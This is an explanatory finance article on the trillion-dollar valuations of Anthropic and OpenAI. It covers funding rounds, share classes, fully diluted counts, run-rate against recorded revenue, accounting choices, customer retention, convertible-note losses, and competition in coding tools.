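# Valuing AI developers at trillions of dollars: pricing power, coding tools and switching costs

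## What investors buy when they value an AI developer in the trillions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google and xAI (the maker of Grok, now part of SpaceX) train comparable models inside larger businesses, so the clearest prices for frontier AI on its own are what investors pay for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion fourteen months later. In November 2026, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

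For most of that time, private investors set the prices among themselves. Carvão (2026) wrote in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street* that public investors would soon have to decide whether they also believed these companies would grow fast enough to justify the price while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Anthropic has since listed its shares. OpenAI is still private and plans to go public in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

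### What the companies sell

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of a model rather than a copy of it. They run the model in data centers, and customers send it text and receive its replies over the internet.

Models read and write that text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Each token takes a little computing to process, so the number of tokens measures how much the customer used and roughly what it cost the developer to serve them. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the business customers and programmers who connect to its models were sending and receiving more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

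The simplest way to charge for a chat application is a flat monthly subscription. In mid-2026 Claude Pro cost $20 a month and Claude Max $100 to $200, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital. Most people who use these applications pay nothing. In March 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and, by OpenAI's count, a little over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every eighteen users. OpenAI has begun to sell advertising to earn money from users who don't subscribe. Anthropic has no plan to do so, according to its prospectus, cited in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

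Businesses more often buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests directly to the model. A bank might use one to sort incoming complaints, for example. The customer pays for each token. InterCapital describes the API as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue and adds that it carries no minimum commitment, though some large customers sign fixed-rate contracts for guaranteed capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Metered revenue grows whenever customers find more uses for the model, with no new contract to negotiate, but it can shrink just as easily.

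Coding agents have become the most important product built on top of the models. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests and changes software with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. A programmer describes a fault or a new feature, and the agent reads the existing code, edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. Each attempt uses tokens, so one task can use far more than a question in a chat window. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that as customers hand over longer jobs, each task uses more tokens and Anthropic collects more money.

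Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Any company with suitable hardware can then run the model or sell access to it. Competition between companies selling the same model pushes its price toward the cost of the computing. That price limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for any job that an open-weight model does well enough.

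A developer's gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering its product, which is mainly the computing that runs the models for customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from a firm that tracks private companies, estimated the margin at about 44%, or 44 cents of each dollar of sales, in the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had published its accounts. Established software companies commonly keep 70 cents or more, because one more user costs them very little. Anthropic's 44 cents also has to cover research, staff and much of the cost of training the next model, so a company can have a respectable gross margin and still lose money.

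### From a share price to a valuation

When a company raises money, it creates new shares and sells them at an agreed price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. For OpenAI's March 2026 round, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) reported an agreed value of $730 billion before the new money. Investors committed $122 billion, which brought the total to the $852 billion that OpenAI announced.

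The new investors' $122 billion bought about 14% of OpenAI. The $852 billion valuation applies the price of their shares to all the others, most of which did not change hands. Amazon promised $50 billion of the new money, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

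The table lists the valuations since late 2024. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* gives all the Anthropic figures, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives OpenAI's earlier rounds.

| Date of round | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | |
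| February 2026 | $380 billion | |
| March 2026 | | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | |
| November 2026 | | $1.25 trillion (round still open in early December) |

In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at almost five times as much as Anthropic. By May 2026 Anthropic's valuation had grown nearly sixteenfold and passed OpenAI's. The amount invested varies widely as a share of the valuation. Anthropic's investors put in $65 billion in May 2026, about 7% of its valuation, while the $11 billion OpenAI had received by November was less than 1% of a $1.25 trillion valuation.

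All of these are prices, and a price is only what some buyer agreed to pay on a certain day. A company's value is what its future cash is worth to its owners today, which buyers can only estimate. OpenAI's latest round shows how far the price can move while the company stays much the same. In September 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026); an earlier report had put the figure at $1.2 trillion. Demand fell short, so OpenAI cut its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and later gave investors extra time to commit, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, which cited the Financial Times. The cut was not all haggling, since OpenAI had also given investors a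 yearly sales figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, which drew on the same newspaper's reporting.

Some investors also expect orders from the developer. O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI*, reported that Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal that would commit Anthropic to buying some $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A supplier that expects such orders can afford to pay more for a share than a pension fund can. These deals don't explain the whole rise in valuation, however, because most of the money in Anthropic's May round came from other investors. Anthropic (2026) attributed $15 billion of the $65 billion to large cloud companies and named four investment firms as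 the round's leaders.

Eric Ries, who advises Anthropic on governance, described investors who had turned the company down at a $5 billion valuation and later begged to invest at up to $1 trillion. "I’m reflexively sceptical any time people are willing to pay any price," he said, as quoted in The Irish Times. According to the same article, the valuation is less extravagant than it looks because sales had grown faster than the valuation. Investors paid about 37 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue (revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year) in September 2025 and about 20 times in May 2026.

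### The chain of assumptions

Even at twenty times sales, investors were paying for profits that did not exist yet, from a company much larger than the Anthropic of May. Its run-rate revenue was then $47 billion. At PitchBook's estimated margin of 44%, that would leave about $21 billion a year before research, staff and the other costs of running the company. An owner who could keep all of it would need about 46 years to recover $965 billion.

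Those profits depend on several conditions holding at once. Businesses and individuals have to spend a great deal on AI every year. The developer has to win a large share of that spending against capable rivals and keep its customers, many of whom have no contract obliging them to stay. It has to charge well above what each token costs to serve, even where open-weight models are cheap. Its costs also have to grow more slowly than its sales, which is hard when developers have already promised so much of their future revenue to suppliers. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report that put OpenAI's chip and data center commitments at more than $665 billion, and Rijo found that Anthropic owed at least $269 billion for computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone.

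A multiplication ties these together:

yearly profit = market × share won × portion kept × (gross margin − other costs as a share of sales)

In an invented example with round numbers, a market has sales of $1 trillion a year. The developer wins 30% of it and keeps 90% of what it won, which gives sales of $270 billion. Its gross margin is 60%, and research, staff and everything else take 30% of sales, which leaves 30%, or $81 billion a year, as profit. At 15 times profit, the company would be worth about $1.2 trillion.

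If the market is as big as investors hoped and customers are loyal, but the gross margin is only 45%, serving those customers costs 55 cents per dollar of sales instead of the expected 40. Profit is then 15% of sales, or about $40 billion. Reducing the gross margin by a quarter halves the profit and, at the same multiple, the valuation. PitchBook found a similar effect in its model of Anthropic, where a gross margin below 35% cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. That threshold was only nine points below the margin PitchBook estimated at the time.

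Marking every term down a little and multiplying the markdowns can easily make any company look overpriced. Skeptics should be cautious for two reasons. First, each term could turn out higher as well as lower, and a market twice the expected size would make up for the poor margin in the example. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and a forecaster who had trimmed every term then would have missed a 47-fold rise in under a year and a half. Second, the terms affect one another. A price cut lowers margin but may win share, which offsets some of the loss. However, customers who can leave easily can also bargain hard, so a developer that struggles to keep them will probably struggle to hold its prices too, and two terms would fall together.

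### Why software development came first

Programming was the first large business use of language models. Code is text, which is what these models produce, and it is unusually easy to check. An agent can compile a program, run its tests and use the results to correct its own mistakes before a person looks at the work. Programmers are also expensive, so a tool that saves them a few hours a week can justify a substantial bill. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, attributes Claude Code's success in large companies to its ability to reason through many steps across the whole process of building software.

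Claude Code, fully launched in May 2025, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by that September and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. The Week's *Is ChatGPT's AI crown slipping?* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost entirely because businesses wanted its coding tools. Those tools probably include more than Claude Code, which in February accounted for under a fifth of Anthropic's $14 billion in annualized revenue. If the report is right, much of the demand must have come through the API, from companies that build their own coding tools on Claude. OpenAI's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after June, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave coding tools part of the credit for the recovery, Deutscher reported.

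Software development is the best available test of the trillion-dollar valuations. Customers are already paying for coding tools, at least two strong suppliers are competing for that spending, and the buyers are technical people who can compare tools on their own work and see what they cost. Forrester notes that some organizations have already pulled back because of token costs. If a developer cannot hold its prices and customers here, where its product works best, it is hard to see why it would in law or accounting. Success in software would be weaker evidence about those fields, because a contract or a tax opinion does not come with tests that an agent can run before handing it over.

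## Reading the headline price and the revenue behind it

Analysts often express a valuation as a multiple of sales, and both numbers depend on what the analyst counts. Anthropic first offered shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). News organizations used the same top price of $78 a share to value the company at either $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion. Its yearly sales were $35 billion, $68 billion or $81 billion, depending on the period. Most of the explanation is in the prospectus, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

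### Share classes

A post-money valuation treats all of a company's shares as identical, though in private funding rounds they usually aren't. New investors tend to buy preferred shares, which carry protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The usual protection is a liquidation preference, which means that if somebody buys the company at a low price, the preferred holders get their money back before anyone else receives anything.

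Suppose a start-up has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $100 each, raising $1 billion. Its headline, or post-money, valuation is 100 million shares times $100, or $10 billion. Suppose also that a buyer will pay either $15 billion or $500 million for the company, with equal probability. At $15 billion, every share receives $150. At $500 million, the preferred holders take everything, or $50 a share, because they have a claim to the first $1 billion, and the common shares get nothing. On average, a preferred share is worth $100, which is what the investors paid, and a common share is worth $75. All the shares together are worth $7.75 billion, so the headline valuation is 29% too high even though the investors paid a fair price.

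In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) did this for 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from the companies' legal filings and modeled what each class was worth. The reported valuations averaged 48% above the estimated fair value, and almost half of the companies fell below $1 billion after the correction. Some investors had stronger protection than in the example, such as a guaranteed return if the company went public.

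Simply subtracting 48% from Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion would be a mistake, because the protections are worth most when a bad outcome is likely, and the average comes from much smaller companies. Going public also removes most of the problem, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before the sale, its Class A and Class N shares have identical rights except on voting and conversion, so the market price of one is a fair guide to the economic value of the other. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation still comes from a private round, so the caution about these protections applies to it in full.

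Anthropic's share classes differ in control. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have no vote. The founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust holds Class T stock that lets it choose a majority of the board. Neither Class F nor Class T has any claim on profits. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter's study of the filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted that any return to new Class A holders is at the discretion of those in control, as it is at other companies with two tiers of voting shares.

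### Suppliers among the shareholders

Alongside the public sale, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. All seven make computing equipment or rent it out. They agreed to pay the IPO price and take non-voting Class N stock, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). At the top of the price range, their purchases would make up 29% of the $90.4 billion total.

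As with Nvidia's and Microsoft's earlier investment, a supplier can gain from such a purchase even if the shares are overpriced. If a chip maker invests $1 billion and the relationship brings it an extra $1 billion of chip sales at a 50% gross margin, the $500 million of gross profit offsets half of what it paid for the shares. A supplier's investment is therefore weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than the same sum from an investor that doesn't sell to the company.

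The effect was probably modest for Anthropic's IPO. The suppliers accepted whatever price the public sale produced, and most of the money still had to come from other investors. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a final price above the planned range of $70 to $78.

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is more complicated. Cape Fear Advisors traced it through Amazon's accounts in an earlier part of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and holds an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It also offers Anthropic a credit line, from which Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity. Google is an investor too. Anthropic owes it about $121.3 billion for future cloud services, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the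 cash in these arrangements goes from Anthropic to its investors, so the arrangements are more likely to increase those investors' sales than Anthropic's.

### How one share price gave $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion

The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) carried a Reuters calculation that multiplied $78 by the number of shares that would exist after the sale. A day later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, gave a fully diluted figure, which also counts shares that people have a right to receive but that don't exist yet. Most of those people are employees who hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough.

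| Shares included | Number | Value at $78 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing after the sale | 13.09 billion | $1.02 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Plus options and restricted stock units | 15.93 billion | $1.24 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| Fully diluted, as news reports gave it | about 18 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Bot Mutiny took the first two share counts from the prospectus, and dividing $1.4 trillion by $78 gives the third. The options and restricted stock units explain only a little over half of the gap between $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion. Another 2 billion shares, worth about $157 billion at $78, must have another source. They can't be the suppliers' shares, because the 13.09 billion already includes those, according to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*. Anthropic's banks could buy up to 124 million extra shares, but those would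 add less than $10 billion. Singh says the higher figure includes "other securities" that could become shares, and convertible notes are the most likely candidate.

The choice of share count can change whether the share price looks cheap or expensive. If an investor values the whole company at $1.2 trillion, each share is worth $92 with 13.09 billion shares, but only $67 with 18 billion. A price of $83 looks cheap on the first count and expensive on the second.

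The larger count is closer to the truth because most of these people will probably claim their shares. It is slightly too high, since some employees will leave before their stock units turn into shares, and people who exercise options have to pay for the shares. If the average option let its holder buy a share at $8 (an invented price), Anthropic would collect about $14 billion when holders exercised all 1.77 billion options, which is small next to $1.4 trillion.

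The $1.5 trillion that Oreskovic reported at the final price of $83 fits the fully diluted share count. Private rounds usually count options too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with the $965 billion valuation of May 2026. On that basis, the valuation rose 55% in six months. Using $1.09 trillion instead would give a rise of only 13%.

Both figures also include Anthropic's cash. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026). At $78 a share, the sale would raise about $88 billion more before fees. Roughly $220 billion of the $1.4 trillion was therefore cash and short-term investments, and about $1.2 trillion was the price of the business before accounting for any debts.

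### Run-rate and recorded revenue

Anthropic's preferred measure of its sales is run-rate revenue. Willison (2026) quoted the formula in May from a Reuters column, and Cape Fear Advisors found the same definition in the prospectus:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage-based sales of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year. A 28-day period always contains four weekends, so the result doesn't vary with the number of working days in a month. But multiplying by 13 magnifies anything unusual in the period. If one customer spent an extra $500 million in those four weeks on a one-off project, run-rate revenue would rise by $6.5 billion. An investor paying 19 times run-rate revenue would then add more than $120 billion to the company's value.

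Recorded revenue is what a company books for services it has already delivered. Anthropic recorded $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and then nearly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. (Reuters had reported $16.8 billion before the official figure came out.) Sacra's figures for the first nine months and for 2025 as a whole allow the last four quarters to be set side by side:

| Quarter | Recorded revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
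|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The four quarters add up to $35.3 billion. Four times the latest quarter is $67.8 billion. By the end of October run-rate revenue had reached roughly $81 billion, Dina reported. Each can serve as Anthropic's yearly sales, and each gives a different multiple:

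| Measure of yearly sales | Amount | $1.5 trillion as a multiple | $1.09 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded over the last twelve months | $35.3 billion | 43 | 31 |
| Third quarter times four | $67.8 billion | 22 | 16 |
| Run-rate at the end of October | $81 billion | 19 | 13 |

The same $83 share price can therefore be 13 or 43 times sales. Someone can make the shares look cheap by pairing the smallest share count with the newest run-rate, or expensive by doing the opposite.

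For a company growing this fast, the twelve-month total is badly out of date. More than a third of the period falls before March, when Anthropic was a fraction of its present size. But it is the only one of the three figures that measures a full year of actual sales, including holidays, price cuts and failed products. The run-rate is the most current, and it would be a good forecast if customers paid a fixed fee. But most of Anthropic's revenue depends on use, so using the run-rate as a forecast means assuming that customers will use its products as much all year as they did in October.

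Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October, after going from $65 billion in July to about $71 billion at the end of September. The growth rate had dropped to 47% in the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Anthropic added less revenue in that quarter than in the one before, for the first time on record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown on a run of models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again. The October figure supports that expectation, as does the fact that growth was 48% in the last quarter of 2025 and nearly tripled afterward. Still, one strong month is weak evidence for a whole year, and companies sometimes revise such figures, as OpenAI did with the yearly sales figure it gave investors.

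The recorded numbers are firmer, though Rijo notes that the financial statements for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, which is normal for results reported partway through a year.

### Sales through cloud partners

When Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, they keep part of the payment. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI record such sales. Anthropic uses gross reporting, so when a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net reporting for some of its partner sales, which means it reports only the part it keeps.

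In a made-up example, a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 of it and the developer spends $50 serving the customer. Under gross reporting, the developer has $100 of revenue, $70 of costs and $30 of profit, a 30% margin. Under net reporting, it has $80 of revenue, $50 of costs and the same $30 of profit, a 37.5% margin. Gross reporting therefore makes a company look cheaper relative to its sales and less profitable per dollar of sales, so an investor comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has to adjust both measures.

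Accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or only an agent. The developer's role depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. Applied to the third quarter, that would reduce the annualized figure from $67.8 billion to between $61 billion and $64 billion, and raise the multiple at $1.5 trillion from 22 to 24 or 25. Choosing between the last twelve months and the last quarter affects the multiple far more. The accounting also doesn't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. In September, Axios compared annualized revenue of more than $65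 billion at Anthropic with more than $40 billion at OpenAI, and Anthropic still led by about $20 billion after the adjustment.

### Contracts, retention and large customers

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, depended on how much customers used. Subscriptions brought in most of the rest. Herrera and Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of the company's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

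The prospectus also gives Anthropic's "remaining performance obligations", the revenue that customers have committed to by contract but Anthropic has not yet earned. This rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Quarterly revenue grew by 47%, so contracts covered a shrinking part of the business. At the third quarter's pace, $13.8 billion is about eleven weeks of sales, and some of it may be spread over several years.

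A low figure partly reflects how Anthropic sells. Few households sign contracts to buy a set amount of power next year, and nobody takes that as a sign that their electric company is about to fail. But those households can rarely switch suppliers by changing a software setting, as Anthropic's customers can. Anthropic seems to see this weakness itself. According to Herrera and Kahn, it has been offering large customers lower prices in return for non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

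Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, while established software companies are usually pleased with 120%. The measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. For every $100 that Anthropic's customers spent in the autumn of 2025, they were spending about $900 a year later.

Net revenue retention combines the effects of customers who spend more and customers who leave, so a figure of 900% doesn't necessarily mean that customers are extremely loyal. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. Nine of them leave, and the tenth increases its spending to $900. Net revenue retention is 900%, though the company has lost 90% of its customers. Nothing suggests that this happened to Anthropic, but the figure would be the same if it had.

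The retention figure also leaves out what customers spend elsewhere. A bank might increase its yearly spending on Claude from $1 million to $9 million and on OpenAI's models from $1 million to $20 million. Anthropic would record 900% retention for that bank, even though its share of the bank's spending on the two had fallen from a half to less than a third. Many customers had also barely started using Claude a year earlier. Claude Code had been fully available for only a few months, so a company that gave it to twenty programmers as a trial in 2025 and to two hundred in 2026 would show a huge increase without having had to decide whether to stay.

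Still, 900% is impressive as a measure of expansion. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. If the retention figure covers roughly the same period, existing customers brought in around three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue. Companies that tried Claude found much more for it to do, which is good evidence about the size of the market.

Gross revenue retention would be a better test of loyalty. It subtracts the spending a company loses from existing customers and ignores any increases, so it can never exceed 100%. For the company with ten customers it would be 10%. Anthropic's customers change models readily. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. So far most of those moves have been from one Claude model to a newer one, but customers still make a fresh choice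 every few months, and a rival with a better model has a chance each time.

Anthropic depends heavily on large customers, though not on any single one. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over twelve months and provided 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Sacra estimates that Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers. They spent an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

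Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, and none exceeded 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers is falling quickly, but these five still averaged more than $1.6 billion each over the nine months, and losing one would be noticeable even for a company of its size.

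Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue over the nine months, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and stricter enforcement would remove part of it.

### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded and found that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes.

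A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion, which can convert into 100 million shares at $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $5 billion. Until the note converts, the company treats it as a debt and updates its value. The debt has grown by $4 billion, so the company records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nobody anything. The loss grows as the share price rises, and the company stops recording such losses once the note converts.

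The older shareholders still lose value, since the lender will get $5 billion of shares for $1 billion. But a fully diluted share count should already include the lender's shares, so an investor who uses that count and also lowers Anthropic's valuation for the $80 billion loss subtracts the same cost twice.

Operating profit or loss is more useful here because it includes the costs of running the business but excludes changes in the value of financing. Commentators have given several figures, and the amended prospectus shows that these mostly describe different periods. The table combines figures from Rijo, Nolan and Sacra, and its "other items" are what remains after subtraction.

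| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion | $33.24 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Revaluation of notes and similar financing | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion | $94.3 billion |
| Other items | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

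Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and another operating loss in the third. The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the quarter.

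Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out charitable charges and shares given to employees as pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. On that measure the company earned about $2.5 billion. Leaving out a large donation program may be reasonable if the program is temporary. Leaving out shares given as pay is harder to justify, because without them the company would have to pay its staff more in cash. The fully diluted share count includes awards Anthropic has already made but not those it will make next year, so the adjusted margin makes the business look somewhat cheaper to run than it is.

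Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic "is profitable", citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. Sacra puts cash from operations at $6.6 billion over nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. The business was bringing in more cash than it spent on operations, which is unusual for a company growing so fast. But Anthropic was still making a small operating loss in the ordinary accounting sense, equal to about 4% of its revenue. That is far from both the $80 billion in the headlines and the tens of billions in yearly profit needed to support a trillion-dollar price.

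### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so what is known of its accounts comes from the writer Ed Zitron, who reported on its audited 2025 statements, and the Financial Times, which verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, much of the gap between the two losses probably comes from revaluing investors' claims on the company.

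OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison favors Anthropic because its figure is from a later period and both companies have grown enormously. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic was also spending far more than it earned, with $4.4 billion going to computing alone, according to Sacra, against revenue of $2.5 billion. It won't be clear whether OpenAI's finances improved as much in 2026 until it publishes newer accounts.

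OpenAI also bought from and sold to its own investors. About 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, a major shareholder and its largest supplier of computing. Roughly 9% of its revenue came from two investors: SoftBank, which paid $867 million, and Microsoft, which paid $303 million. Customers that own part of OpenAI have reasons to buy from it beyond the quality of the product, so their spending is weaker evidence of demand.

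OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 96 times its 2025 revenue and 31 times the $40 billion of annualized revenue that Axios reported in September 2026. Anthropic's comparable multiple, based on its run-rate revenue and fully diluted valuation, is 19. The gap would narrow slightly if OpenAI reported partner sales the way Anthropic does, but OpenAI would need about $67 billion of annualized revenue to match Anthropic's multiple.

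## Measuring the competition in software development tools

Coding tools produced much of the growth that investors are paying for, so a rival that wins programmers away from Claude or ChatGPT also lowers the valuation of Anthropic or OpenAI. The size of the drop depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from coding, which outsiders can only estimate.

### How much revenue depends on coding

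Anthropic's prospectus divides revenue into usage and subscriptions, but doesn't separate coding from other work. Claude Code contributes to both categories, because a freelancer can use it through a monthly subscription while a bank might pay by the token. Usage revenue also combines payments from companies that write software with Claude and companies that use it to answer customers' emails.

The most useful disclosure concerns Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations. In the third quarter of 2026, users who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to GeekPark (2026), a Chinese technology publication that went through the filing. In a company with 1,000 Claude Code users and 1,000 other users, the 50 heaviest Claude Code users would spend about as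 much as the 1,000 other users combined, even before counting the other 950 Claude Code users.

This comparison doesn't measure coding's share of revenue. It compares the heaviest coders with average office workers, even though every product has some heavy users. It also leaves out typical Claude Code users and the entire API, which is Anthropic's largest channel.

Claude Code's revenue, 18% of Anthropic's annualized total in February, gives a low estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue, since other companies also build coding tools on Claude. A high estimate comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and sells expense management software. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. That percentage covers every AI supplier, and it includes what some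 engineering teams pay for the model inside their company's own app, which isn't spending on writing code.

The two percentages put Anthropic's coding revenue at $15 billion and $58 billion a year, based on its October run-rate of $81 billion. The Financial Times report that coding tools drove almost all of Anthropic's growth early in the year suggests the figure is in the upper half of that range. But nobody outside the company can say whether losing a quarter of its coding revenue would cut its total sales by 5% or 18%.

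Coding's share may already be falling. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that engineering teams were spending less than at their summer peak, while customer support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A few large buyers could account for a rise that steep. Kharazian suspects that companies are installing customer service chatbots, and he expects that work to go to cheaper models.

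Anthropic hopes to expand into office work with Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other applications. An early version, released in January 2026, was adopted faster than Claude Code had been at the same stage, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But adoption is a count of users, and it would take 20 office workers paying $75 a month each to match the revenue from one of the programmers who use Anthropic's tools most heavily.

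### Agents, editors and cheap models

Claude Code has three kinds of competitor, and they take different parts of its business.

| Competitor | Examples | What Anthropic loses to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers with their own agents | OpenAI's Codex, Google's coding tools, SpaceX's Grok Build | The programmer and the tokens |
| Editors and assistants that run other companies' models | GitHub Copilot, Cursor before SpaceX bought it | The programmer, though it may still sell the tokens |
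| Cheap or open-weight models | Moonshot's Kimi, Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 | The tokens, though the programmer may keep the same tool |

Codex is the most direct rival to Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI trains a model about as capable as Anthropic's and sells it in a product that does the same job. Google can do this too, and can also fund a price war with money from its other businesses. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* named Codex and SpaceX as the growing competition in coding.

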